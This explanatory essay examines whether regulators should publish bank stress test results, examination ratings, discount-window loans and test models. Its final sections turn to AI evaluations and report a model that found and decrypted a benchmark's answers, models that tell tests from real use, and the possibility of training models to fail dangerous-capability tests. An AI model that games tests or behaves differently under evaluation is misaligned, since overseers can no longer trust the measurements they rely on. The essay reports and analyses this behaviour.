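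## Does publishing bank supervisors' findings prevent runs or cause them?

Insurance regulators worried that people would use a ratio to rank companies. Bank supervisors have a more urgent worry that a published finding of weakness might start a run that destroys the bank. Many depositors can withdraw their money in minutes, but a bank lends or invests most of its deposits, so it cannot repay everyone at once. Withholding findings can also start a run, because depositors who know that some banks are in trouble but not which ones may withdraw their money from sound banks as well.

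### Ten banks and a regulator

Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, worked out how much a regulator should reveal when it knows more about banks than outsiders do. The outsiders in their model are investors who might buy a bank's assets, but the same logic applies to a simpler version with depositors.

Suppose there are ten banks. Strong banks are worth 1.2 and weak ones 0.4. Depositors keep their money in a bank if the bank's expected value is at least 1, and a bank fails if its depositors leave. Depositors know how many banks are weak, but only the regulator knows which ones.

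If nine of the ten banks are strong, the average value is (9 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.4) / 10, or 1.12. If the regulator says nothing, all ten survive because each looks like an average bank. Naming the weak bank would destroy it without helping anyone else.

If only six of the ten banks are strong, the average value is 0.88, so depositors leave every bank if the regulator publishes nothing. Publishing every result saves the six strong banks. But the regulator can save eight by giving a "pass" to the six strong banks and two of the four weak ones. The average value of those eight is (6 × 1.2 + 2 × 0.4) / 8, or exactly 1, so their depositors stay.

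A group of s strong and w weak banks survives if 1.2s + 0.4w ≥ s + w, which simplifies to w ≤ s/3, so three strong banks can protect one weak one.

| Strong banks out of ten | Average value | Saved by silence | Saved by full disclosure | Saved by the best "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.12 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 8 | 1.04 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

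Disclosing nothing works perfectly when eight banks are strong but fails completely when only seven are. This matches the main result of an earlier version of Goldstein and Leitner's paper, which found that a regulator should disclose nothing in normal times and some information, but not all, in bad times.

The pass works even though depositors know that a quarter of the banks that passed are weak, because the odds are just good enough for them to stay. But they have to trust the regulator to keep to its rule. If they suspect that it has passed a third weak bank, the average value they expect falls to 0.93 and all nine banks fail. Depositors also treat a strong bank worth 1.2 as if it were worth 1, which gives each strong bank a reason to publish evidence of its strength.

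The loss that disclosure causes in the nine-strong case illustrates the Hirshleifer effect, in which information can destroy people's ability to share a risk. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described it in 1971. A thousand homeowners can insure each other against fire as long as nobody knows whose house will burn. If a reliable forecast identified the house, its owner could not buy insurance and the others would not need it. In the same way, a weak bank among strong ones can keep its depositors only while they cannot tell which bank is weak.

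Secrecy therefore stops working if outsiders can recompute the result. Suppose the regulator passes six strong banks and two weak ones, and analysts identify the two weak banks from published accounts. Depositors withdraw from those two, and the six strong banks survive, as they would have under full disclosure. If analysts identify only one weak bank, the other seven are worth 1.09 on average and survive.

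A rough calculation can do more damage than an accurate one. Suppose the analysts point to three banks, the two weak ones and a strong one by mistake. Depositors who know the method's error rate will value each at (0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2) / 3, or 0.67, and withdraw from all three. Five banks survive, one fewer than if the regulator had published everything. If outsiders will estimate a result anyway, the regulator may save more banks by publishing the true figure.

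### Other costs and benefits

The example assumes that banks cannot change how strong they are. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, reviewed what happens when banks, investors and supervisors all adjust to disclosure. They favour publishing stress test results, though they describe four drawbacks as well as two benefits.

The more familiar benefit is market discipline. If investors can see that a bank is taking large risks, they will charge it more for funding, which may deter its managers from taking them. Goldstein and Sapra cite the US savings and loan associations of the 1980s, which paid variable interest rates on deposits but earned fixed rates on mortgages. When rates rose, the associations' accounts still showed the mortgages at their original value, so the losses emerged slowly. They argue that reporting market values would have exposed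 the problem sooner and might have made it cheaper to resolve.

Publishing test results also disciplines the supervisors. Outsiders can judge whether the scenario was severe enough and whether the regulator acted on the results, as critics of Europe's 2010 test did. This benefit would exist even if investors learned nothing new about the banks.

Goldstein and Sapra count the Hirshleifer effect among the costs of disclosure, and apply it to banks that lend to each other to cover unexpected withdrawals. A bank that publishes a bad result may lose access to these loans just when it needs them. *The dark side of stress tests* (2018) combines a model of this lending with data from the 2011 and 2014 tests, and concludes that disclosure lowers expected risk-adjusted profits for a sizeable share of banks, especially those most important to the financial system.

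Disclosure can also make banks short-sighted. Suppose a bank can make short-term loans that earn 60 in the first year and 40 later, or long-term loans that earn 40 in the first year and 70 later. The long-term loans earn more in total, 110 instead of 100. But if investors see only the first year's result, they may mistake a bank that made long-term loans for a weak one. Shareholders who plan to sell soon would then prefer the short-term loans.

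A third cost arises because depositors care about what other depositors will do. Each has some private information about a bank, perhaps from working with it, but a published result is the one thing that everyone has seen. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed how this distorts people's decisions. In their model, the weight that each person puts on the public signal is

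α / (α + β(1 − r))

In a simple model, a depositor gives the public signal a weight of α/(α + β(1 − r)), where α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of the depositor's private information, and r, between 0 and 1, measures how much the depositor wants to act like everyone else. If the two sources are equally precise and r is 0, each gets half the weight, which is the best use of the information. If r is 0.8, the public signal gets 83% of the weight. Errors in private information tend to cancel out across thousands of depositors, but an error in a published stress test pushes them all the same way.

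Finally, supervisors learn from bank share and bond prices. If investors rely on the official results instead of doing their own research, supervisors may learn little new from those prices.

To limit these harms, Goldstein and Sapra's 2012 draft suggested publishing results for the banking system as a whole instead of for each bank. Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, a summary of their work, likewise urges caution about detail on individual institutions. Aggregate results would preserve risk sharing and still let people judge the supervisors. But they would not help in the six-strong case above, because depositors there need to know which banks are safe. They already know that the average bank is worth 0.88, and are running because of it.

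### Borrowers' names in the newspapers

The closest thing to an experiment on exposing weak banks took place in the Great Depression. In February 1932 a new government agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), began lending to struggling banks in confidence. That July, Congress required the RFC to send it monthly reports of new loans. On 22 August the Clerk of the House of Representatives unexpectedly published a partial list of borrowers, and more lists followed.

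Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, compared banks named on the published lists of emergency borrowers with borrowers the lists left out. Depositors withdrew more from the named banks. Comparing borrowers with each other is much better than comparing them with other banks, because a bank that needed emergency money was probably already losing deposits. The two groups could still have differed in other ways, since the first lists covered only recent loans.

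An earlier version of the study, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), also found that the stigma faded for banks on the early lists once later lists named others. This may be because each borrower looks less unusual on a long list. If so, the worst policy may be to expose a few names and keep the rest secret, which is what usually happens in a leak.

The 1932 evidence shows that publication can drive depositors away, but most savers today are probably less likely to react that way. Federal deposit insurance did not begin until 1934, so everyone with money in a bank on the published list had reason to worry. The evidence is more relevant to banks that rely on large uninsured deposits, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

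Six months after the first list, a wider banking panic led to the opposite kind of disclosure. President Roosevelt closed every US bank on 6 March 1933 and allowed them to reopen in stages from 13 March, starting with those that officials considered sound. Customers could therefore infer what supervisors thought of a bank from the date it reopened.

Using records on individual banks, Jaremski and Richardson found that banks that reopened quickly received more deposits than banks that reopened only a few weeks later, and that the late reopeners still carried a stigma at the end of the decade. Deposits also moved from counties whose banks had mostly reopened late to counties whose banks had reopened early. But Jaremski and Richardson could not detect any effect on how quickly those counties recovered.

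The reopening worked like the "pass" in the example, except that the government had closed the banks before it published any good results. Nobody could run on a bank that had not yet passed, because it was still closed.

### The 2009 US stress test

In early 2009, investors doubted whether the largest US banks could survive the recession. The Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets, and had to decide whether to publish each bank's results.

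On the day the banks received their results, Hennessey, who had been President George W. Bush's chief economic adviser until that January, wrote in *Should bank stress test results be public?* that he generally favoured giving everyone the same information. But he worried that a bank could be healthy enough to survive and still rank near the bottom, and that publishing its rank might itself cause trouble.

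The regulators published the results on 7 May. They estimated that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion over two years in the adverse scenario. Nine banks had enough capital to absorb their losses, and the other ten needed about $75 billion more between them, including $34 billion for Bank of America.

The regulators had just named ten banks that were short of capital, but no run followed. The banks had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury had promised to supply whatever they could not raise privately. By November, all of them except GMAC, a car-loan company that had become a bank, had met their targets without new government money.

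Goldstein and Sapra credit part of this success to supervisors announcing in advance what a bank needed to pass, what it would have to do if it failed, and what they themselves would do. The promise of public money was probably at least as important. In the ten-bank example, when six banks are strong, a government that publishes everything can save all four weak banks by giving each of them 0.6. Their depositors then have no reason to withdraw, even though they know which banks were weak.

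Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017), in *Runs versus Lemons*, developed this idea into a theory of why some governments' tests reveal more than others'. A government can safely expose weak banks if its finances are strong enough to stop any run that results; otherwise it has to be vaguer. The theory fits the contrast between the 2009 US test and the lenient European one a year later, when several European governments were struggling to borrow. But European regulators also had other reasons for leniency, and two tests are a small sample.

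It is also hard to separate the effect of publication from everything else the US authorities were doing. They had already put capital into the banks and guaranteed much of the banks' new debt, and bank shares had been rising since early March.

Share prices on the days around the announcement show more clearly what investors learned. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had already largely worked out which banks would need capital, but had been less successful at estimating how much. Shares in banks with larger shortfalls than expected did worse than shares in banks with smaller shortfalls than expected.

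This supports both sides of the argument about recomputation. Secrecy would not have protected the weak banks, because investors already knew which ones they were. But the official figures were useful because investors had not known how large the problem was, and that uncertainty can be enough to keep them from lending.

### What investors learned from later tests

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law of 2010, made stress tests annual and required their results to be public. In calmer years, the average share price reaction to the results has often been small, but investors may still have learned from them. If shares in half of the tested banks rise by 2% and shares in the other half fall by 2%, the average change is zero even though investors have learned something about every bank.

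Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, avoided this problem by measuring the size of each change but not its direction, after allowing for movements in the wider market. They also measured trading volume, since people tend to trade more when they receive news. Both measures were unusually high when the Federal Reserve published its results. The effect was larger for banks that were riskier or had more debt.

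They also looked for signs that investors and analysts had stopped doing their own research, the last of the drawbacks Goldstein and Sapra list, and found none. They found no unusual price movements before the results came out, which would have suggested leaks.

These findings show that published stress tests inform investors, but they do not show that publication prevents runs. Nobody has observed the same banks in the same years with the results kept secret. In most of those years, the large banks also held well over their minimum capital, so the published results identified few weak ones. Supervisors have not yet had to use the annual tests, as they used the 2009 test, to tell a frightened public that particular banks were short of money.

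### Why examination ratings stay secret

The same agencies that publish stress test results keep their examination ratings confidential. Most US banks have a full examination every 12 to 18 months. The ratings, called CAMELS, cover capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. In the speech *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision noted that the overall rating can affect whether regulators approve a bank's applications and how much it pays for deposit insurance (Bowman, 2026).

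In a proposal on its disclosure rules, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave two main reasons for secrecy. Published criticism could drive away customers and investors and perhaps cause a run (OCC, 2026). Publication could also make both sides less candid, because examiners might soften their criticism to avoid causing harm and bankers might stop volunteering bad news.

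The candour argument explains why examinations can be secret while stress tests are public. A stress test relies mostly on data that the bank must submit in a standard form, whereas an examiner also depends on what managers choose to mention, such as a doubt about a large borrower.

*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a theoretical paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, examines a bargain in which the regulator has to go easier on banks that admit to problems in order to get honest answers. Uninsured lenders expect this leniency and charge the banks more for it. If the regulator publishes its findings, honest answers become harder to get, so the regulator spends more on monitoring and sets capital requirements that are too high and too similar across banks.

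The Philadelphia paper also predicts that disclosure is best when the regulator's own model is relatively inaccurate. The SEC reasoned almost the reverse when it withheld liquidity figures partly because they were imprecise. But the SEC was concerned about readers, while the paper's prediction concerns what banks will admit.

Several older studies tested whether examiners' ratings contain anything investors don't already know. DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (*The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices*, 2001) found that examiners uncovered information about banks' safety that took months to show up in the price of the banks' bonds.

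That advantage does not last long. Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000), in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, found that supervisors' assessments generally predicted a bank's future performance less accurately than market prices did, unless the inspection was recent. Cole and Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, found that a statistical model based on public accounts usually predicted failures better than supervisors' ratings that were more than two quarters old.

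Investors would therefore learn something new from a recent rating, but they could often learn more from their own calculations than from an old one. As ratings age, keeping them secret matters less for preventing runs and becomes harder to justify.

US regulators have had to publish their formal enforcement orders since about 1990, which provides some evidence on how depositors respond to bad news from supervisors. Gilbert and Vaughan (2001), in *Do Depositors Care about Enforcement Actions?*, looked for unusual withdrawals or higher deposit rates after the Federal Reserve announced such orders and found neither.

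That result weakens the claim that any published criticism will start a run. But most of the depositors were insured, and customers in the 1990s could not move their money with a phone. An enforcement order also usually comes with a plan to fix the problem, unlike a rating on its own.

### Wider sharing, but not with the public

US regulators are now loosening the rules on confidential supervisory information. Bowman argued in January 2026 that the definition of such information had become vague and too broad. Banks could hesitate to warn each other about new kinds of fraud, because an unauthorised disclosure might bring criminal penalties. Bowman also said that secrecy could "shield abusive supervisory behaviors" and that the Federal Reserve was considering exemptions. The Fed had already published some of its internal supervision manuals, so the public could learn more about how it supervises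 banks without seeing its findings.

The two other federal bank regulators have gone further. In June the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, proposed the first major revision of its disclosure rules in about 30 years. Currently, a bank needs the FDIC's approval to show its examination findings to almost anyone outside the bank. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) would let a bank share these findings for business purposes with its affiliates, lawyers, auditors, majority shareholder, service providers and future senior executives. Before agreeing to a merger, a bank could also share them with up to three potential partners in five years. Most recipients outside the corporate group would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the FDIC could enforce in court.

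The OCC followed in August by proposing six similar exceptions. Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules* says the OCC's version is broader in purpose and more detailed, and would also cover certain nonprofit organisations and trade associations. The OCC would remove a reference to criminal penalties from its rules because it believes the threat discourages lawful sharing, but it could still refer a serious leak to prosecutors.

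The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) moved the comment deadline for its proposal to 5 October, the same day as the OCC's. Neither proposal would make current ratings public. A merger partner or a technology supplier could learn of a bank's problems, but a depositor with $1 million in the bank could not. Giving more people the findings may still make leaks more likely.

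The FDIC would let banks release findings that are at least 25 years old, because it believes most reasons for secrecy have weakened by then. Researchers could then compare what examiners knew with what later happened. Studies of how quickly ratings go out of date suggest that a much shorter delay might be safe for most banks, though an old report could still embarrass a bank whose management has not changed.

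The FDIC also asked whether law firms or trade associations should be able to collect findings from many banks and publish aggregate results, and how to stop readers from working out which bank a finding concerned. This is hard with small groups. If three banks have an average rating of 3, and two of them share their ratings of 2 and 3 with each other, they can work out that the third is rated 4.

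Regulators have tightened their own security while loosening the rules on sharing. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had accessed officials' emails, some containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* that in July 2026 the agencies said they would send and store less of the most sensitive material, partly by reviewing it at the banks. They also promised to tell banks within 72 hours if someone compromised their data.

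Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reported that banks had urged regulators to limit rating downgrades and perhaps abolish the separate rating for management. On 4 December 2026 regulators finalised a package of changes to the ratings, part of a wider effort to give less weight to nonfinancial matters, according to Hill (2026), in *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks*. The changes could also make the ratings easier for outsiders to estimate, because outsiders can see most of a bank's capital, earnings and bad loans in its quarterly reports but not an examiner's opinion of its managers.

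### Secret loans from the central bank

A central bank can stop a run by lending to a sound bank that is short of cash. The Federal Reserve does this through its discount window, where banks borrow against assets such as bonds. But many banks avoid the window because they fear that others will see borrowing as a sign of trouble, a problem economists call stigma.

In *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2015) estimated how much more banks would pay to avoid borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve had begun to auction loans to groups of banks, which looked less desperate than borrowing alone. Banks could use much the same collateral for either kind of loan, so they had little reason to bid more at auction than the discount window charged, but they often did. On average, banks were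 willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more to avoid the window, and 1.26 points more after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. On a $1 billion, 28-day loan, those premiums come to about $340,000 and $980,000.

The Federal Reserve kept the borrowers' names secret, and the news organisation Bloomberg sued for them. Bloomberg won, and the Federal Reserve released the crisis records in March 2011. By then, the Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to disclose future loans after about two years, including the borrower's name, the amount, the interest rate and information about the collateral. Disclosure is due at the end of the eighth quarter after the one in which the Federal Reserve made the loan. For a loan made on 15 March 2023, that was 31 March 2025.

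Publishing borrowers' names after a delay is a compromise between the two dangers. By the time the names appear, a bank has usually repaid the loan or failed, so depositors have little reason to run. The public can still check whether the central bank lent to insolvent banks or favoured particular ones. Anbil's results favour the stricter policy of never revealing the borrowers, which Anbil concluded would reduce stigma.

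Later evidence is more favorable to delayed disclosure. *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures* (Kleymenova, 2016) found that releasing the crisis records reduced banks' funding costs. What investors learned seems to have reassured them. But banks also responded by holding more liquid assets and fewer risky ones, perhaps to avoid needing the discount window again. This makes each bank safer, but may also reduce lending to businesses and households.

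Keeping a borrower's name secret for two years protects it only if nobody can identify it sooner. Every Thursday the Federal Reserve publishes its balance sheet, including the total it has lent through the discount window. The law also requires a weekly statement for each of the 12 regional Reserve Banks, and for many years these statements showed how much each Reserve Bank had lent. Suppose lending in one region jumped by $6 billion in a week and only two banks there had enough collateral to borrow that much. If one of them had just reported plenty of cash, traders would suspect that the other had borrowed the money.

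The Federal Reserve has since combined loans, securities and some other assets into one line in the regional statements. This hides small loans well, but a very large one may still stand out because the Federal Reserve's securities holdings usually change gradually and predictably.

In August 2007, the Bank of England disclosed that it had lent about £1.6 billion overnight but did not name the borrower. The size of the loan prompted a search for the borrower, and every large British bank was under suspicion until Barclays confirmed soon afterward that it had taken the loan, blaming a technical fault in the settlement system. Barclays was not in serious trouble at the time, but the episode made other banks more reluctant to borrow from the Bank of England.

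## Should the test be published as well as the result?

Until 2025 the Federal Reserve kept many details of its stress test models secret, so outsiders could not check the results it published. If a regulator publishes its method, outsiders can look for mistakes and try to recompute the result. But banks also learn which risks the test underestimates, and may take more of them.

Banks have had more reason to favor assets on which the test's model projects smaller losses since 2020, when the results began to affect their capital requirements. Each large bank must hold a "stress capital buffer" equal to the largest fall in its capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5%. If it then swaps some assets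 for ones with smaller projected losses, so that its ratio falls only to 9.8%, its buffer drops to 2.7%. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, that frees $4 billion of capital, even if a real recession would hurt it just as much.

### When should a regulator hide its model?

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) analyses this choice mathematically. The paper assumes that a bank understands its risky assets better than the regulator does, but wants to take more risk than is good for society. The regulator's model gives a rough estimate of how the assets would perform in a crisis, and the bank passes if the estimate is high enough. A bank that fails must replace the risky assets with safe ones, and is also harmed in other ways, for example by a fall in its share price.

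A bank that knows the estimate in advance will buy any risky asset that passes, even one it knows to be bad. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to consider the asset's chance of passing. If a pass would earn the bank g and a fail would cost it c, it buys the asset only if that chance is at least c / (c + g). Bad assets are less likely to pass, so secrecy gives the bank a reason to avoid the ones it knows to be bad.

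Suppose a bank can make a batch of risky loans that is equally likely to be good or bad, and only the bank knows which. Either kind earns the bank $10 million if it passes. A good batch is worth $10 million to society, and a bad one costs society $10 million. The regulator's standard test passes 80% of good batches and 30% of bad ones.

If failing costs the bank $15 million, it will lend only when it has at least a 60% chance of passing, so it makes only good loans. Society gains an average of $4 million (0.5 × 0.8 × $10 million). If the bank knew the estimate, it would also make the bad loans that pass, and the average gain would fall to $2.5 million.

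The table also includes an easier test, which passes 90% of good batches and 50% of bad ones, and a harder test, which passes 60% of good batches and 15% of bad ones.

| Cost to the bank of failing | Test | Society's average gain, estimate revealed | Society's average gain, estimate secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | Standard | $2.5 million | $4.0 million |
| $60 million | Standard | $2.5 million | $0 |
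| $60 million | Easier | $2.0 million | $4.5 million |
| $3 million | Standard | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $3 million | Harder | $2.25 million | $3.0 million |

When failing costs $60 million, the bank needs an 86% chance of passing, so under the standard test it avoids even good loans. Banks have long complained that secret models cause this kind of uncertainty. But the regulator can solve the problem by making the test easier instead of revealing the estimate. Leitner and Williams prove that full secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can freely choose how hard the test is.

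Partial disclosure can do better still when banks' appetite for risk is strong relative to the cost of failing. If failing costs only $3 million, the bank will gamble on bad loans unless the regulator uses the harder test, which also rejects 40% of good batches. Suppose the regulator instead keeps the standard test but tells the bank whether its loans would pass the harder one. If they would, the bank makes them, good or bad. If they would not, a good batch still has a 50% chance of passing the standard test, and a bad one has only an 18% chance. The bank needs a 23% chance of passing for lending to be worthwhile, so it makes only the good loans. Society's average gain rises to $3.25 million.

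Fully disclosing the test can work better than keeping it fully secret when banks differ greatly but must all take the same test. In that case, a test easy enough to reassure a cautious bank may be too easy to deter a reckless one.

These results leave out an important benefit of publication, which is that outsiders might improve the model. They also leave out the danger that a real bank with the regulator's equations can search thousands of assets for those whose risks the equations underestimate, because the bank in the theory chooses between only one safe asset and one risky one.

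### Predictable results from secret models

Until 2019, the Federal Reserve described its stress-test models only in broad terms. That year it began to publish more about their structure and main variables, and to show how they treated hypothetical loan portfolios. In 2016, Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, had argued that full disclosure would let banks take risks that the test captured poorly.

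But the results were becoming predictable even while the models were secret. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, examined four rounds of published results. For the 18 banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in one year were almost perfectly correlated with those in the other, so an outsider could have used the 2013 results to predict how the banks' projected losses would compare with one another in 2014.

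American Banker reported that the test's results had become predictable partly because the Federal Reserve's models and the banks' balance sheets had stabilised. A consistent test of similar portfolios should give similar answers, so predictable results do not prove that banks were gaming the test. But each year of published results gives banks more data for working out how the models treat different loans, so a regulator that publishes results and rarely changes its model will find the model harder to keep secret.

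### The lawsuit and the 2025 proposal

On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve promised to publish its models and invite comments on them. Banking and business groups sued the next day, arguing that the law required the Federal Reserve to consult the public before using models and scenarios that determine capital requirements. Bowman (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, complained that the Federal Reserve had acted only once a lawsuit became inevitable.

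In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the details of its supervisory stress test, as described in its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The test combines 21 smaller models, which estimate items such as credit card and trading losses. For each model, the Federal Reserve released any equations, variables and coefficients, along with known limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It also proposed to invite comments every year on the scenarios and any important changes to the models.

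*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a memo by the Federal Reserve's staff, defines an important change as one that could move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the banks' ratios by at least 0.1 points on average. The Federal Reserve would have to consult the public about any such change.

The proposal also made the scenarios easier to predict. For example, share prices would fall by 50%, plus half of any percentage gain over the previous year or minus half of any loss, with the adjustment capped at 10 percentage points. After a year in which shares rose by 12%, they would fall by 56% in the scenario. A bank could work out much of this before the Federal Reserve published anything.

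To stop banks from rearranging their assets after seeing a scenario, the staff proposed to test the assets that banks held on 30 September and publish the draft scenario around 15 October. This would prevent last-minute changes, but the models would be public all year, so a bank could still move gradually into assets for which the models predict lower losses.

Publication also helps banks more than outsiders. A bank can put its own loan records into the published equations and closely estimate its result. Investors, who don't have those records, can make only a rough estimate from the bank's public accounts. The Federal Reserve still expects the disclosures to help investors and rating agencies judge a bank's risks.

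### The governors' disagreement

Bowman argued that banks should be able to understand and challenge the rules that determine their capital. In a statement with the same title, Waller (2025) expected public feedback to improve the models and scenarios. The staff added that banks could plan better if they knew how a new business would affect their capital requirements.

Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, was the only governor to vote against the proposal. In a statement, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would buy assets whose risks the models underestimated and use temporary hedges that they could not maintain in a real crisis. If many banks bought the same assets, the test could create a new danger. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and copy the Federal Reserve's. The staff conceded in their memo that such a "model monoculture" was possible.

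Barr also expected public comments to weaken the test over time, because banks would object to features that raised their requirements and ignore those that lowered them. If the change proved to be a mistake, the Federal Reserve could not make the published models secret again.

Part of the disagreement was about changes to the models rather than their publication. The staff estimated how each change would have affected the average fall in banks' capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests.

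| | Effect on the fall in capital ratios, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fall under the old models | 2.1 |
| New credit risk models | −0.4 |
| New securities models | +0.1 |
| New market risk models | −0.2 |
| New operational risk model | −0.5 |
| New revenue models | +0.7 |
| Fall under the new models | 1.8 |

Barr calculated that the credit, market and operational changes together would make banks look about $115 billion better capitalised. The staff also included the revenue models, which offset most of that, and estimated that capital buffers would have been only 0.23 percentage points lower on average. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new revenue models rely on banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates optimistic.

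The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two US mortgage companies that the government took over in 2008, supports Barr's warning that published models might stagnate. Their regulator set out its stress test in a public regulation. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that the regulator never updated the model's estimates while the test was in use, so the test greatly underestimated mortgage defaults. A secret model would also have failed if nobody had updated it, but a regulator that must consult the public before each important change is more likely to delay.

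Barr had earlier suggested separating capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Banks would then gain less by gaming the test, and the Federal Reserve could change it more freely.

### What the Federal Reserve adopted

Consultation can give banks time to prepare for a test. The Federal Reserve published draft scenarios for its 2026 test in October 2025 but tested the assets that banks held at the end of December. Cook (2026), in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, warned that this gave banks a chance to "change their answers to score better". The Federal Reserve removed most of the incentive to do so by freezing capital buffers until 2027. Barr opposed the freeze because it left requirements based on out-of-date information.

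All 32 banks stayed above their minimum requirements in the June results, but the Federal Reserve (2026) said these results would not affect their capital buffers. The 2026 test therefore provides little evidence of how much banks will game a published test when the results do affect their buffers.

The Federal Reserve adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, the final rules largely follow the proposals. The public can comment each year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. Barr dissented again, saying the test could no longer assess the largest banks' capital effectively.

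The rules also apply two market shocks each year to banks with large trading businesses and count the larger loss. This should make gaming harder, because a hedge against one may not help with the other. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's two most recent results. A bank that improves one year's result by 0.8 percentage points through a temporary trick could then cut its buffer by 0.4 points in each of two years.

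### Why AI evaluators keep questions private

AI developers train their models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include published test questions and answers. A model can then score well by remembering the answers. Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match a popular public test (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, though the most advanced models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones.

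Encrypting a test's answers may not be enough to keep them from the model being tested. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had twice worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a public test of web research, then found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them.

Developers can also tune a model to a test by trying many versions and publishing the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, but luck moves each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be about 10 points too high on average. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this, because the developer needs only the scores.

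FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how evaluators can check whether a model has memorised a test's solutions. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has access to many of its problems and solutions, but Epoch keeps others as a held-out set. In January 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems in the hardest tier, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. If the model had memorised solutions, it would probably have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. The numbers are small, though, and the held-out problems may have been easier.

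Private questions have drawbacks too. Outside mathematicians cannot check them for errors, so readers have to trust Epoch. Also, when an evaluator tests a model through the developer's servers, the developer could record the questions unless an agreement or technical safeguard prevents it.

Some questions are also too hazardous to publish. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which the nonprofit SecureBio developed with other researchers, measures how well AI models can solve practical problems in virus laboratories. Its 322 questions could help someone misuse a virus, so the developers share them only with selected organisations. They did publish the overall scores. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on the test. The SEC does almost the reverse with funds' value at risk, publishing most of the inputs and withholding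 the result.

### Banks and AI models respond differently

A bank that prepares for a stress test changes the portfolio the regulator is measuring. If the regulator's model is accurate, these changes make the bank safer. The harm comes from the model's errors, so correcting them also reduces opportunities for gaming.

The same AI model can behave differently in a test than in real use, even if its developer didn't intend it to. When Anthropic (2025) suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Keeping the questions private doesn't solve this problem, because a model may recognise that a situation is artificial even if it has never seen it before.

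The error that publishing a test can cause also depends on what the test measures. A model that has memorised the answers to a mathematics test looks more capable than it is. If it has memorised the answers to a virology test, it may look more dangerous than it is, which is a safer mistake. In dangerous-capability evaluations, a score that is too low is the greater worry. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to refuse or fail them while leaving the same knowledge available to anyone who phrased the questions differently.

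Evaluators can publish their scoring method and a few sample questions so that outsiders have something to check. They can also release old questions after replacing them, as exam boards do. That works for mathematics, but a hazardous virology question may be just as dangerous after it has been replaced.

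## What must AI developers publish, and what do they report only to governments?

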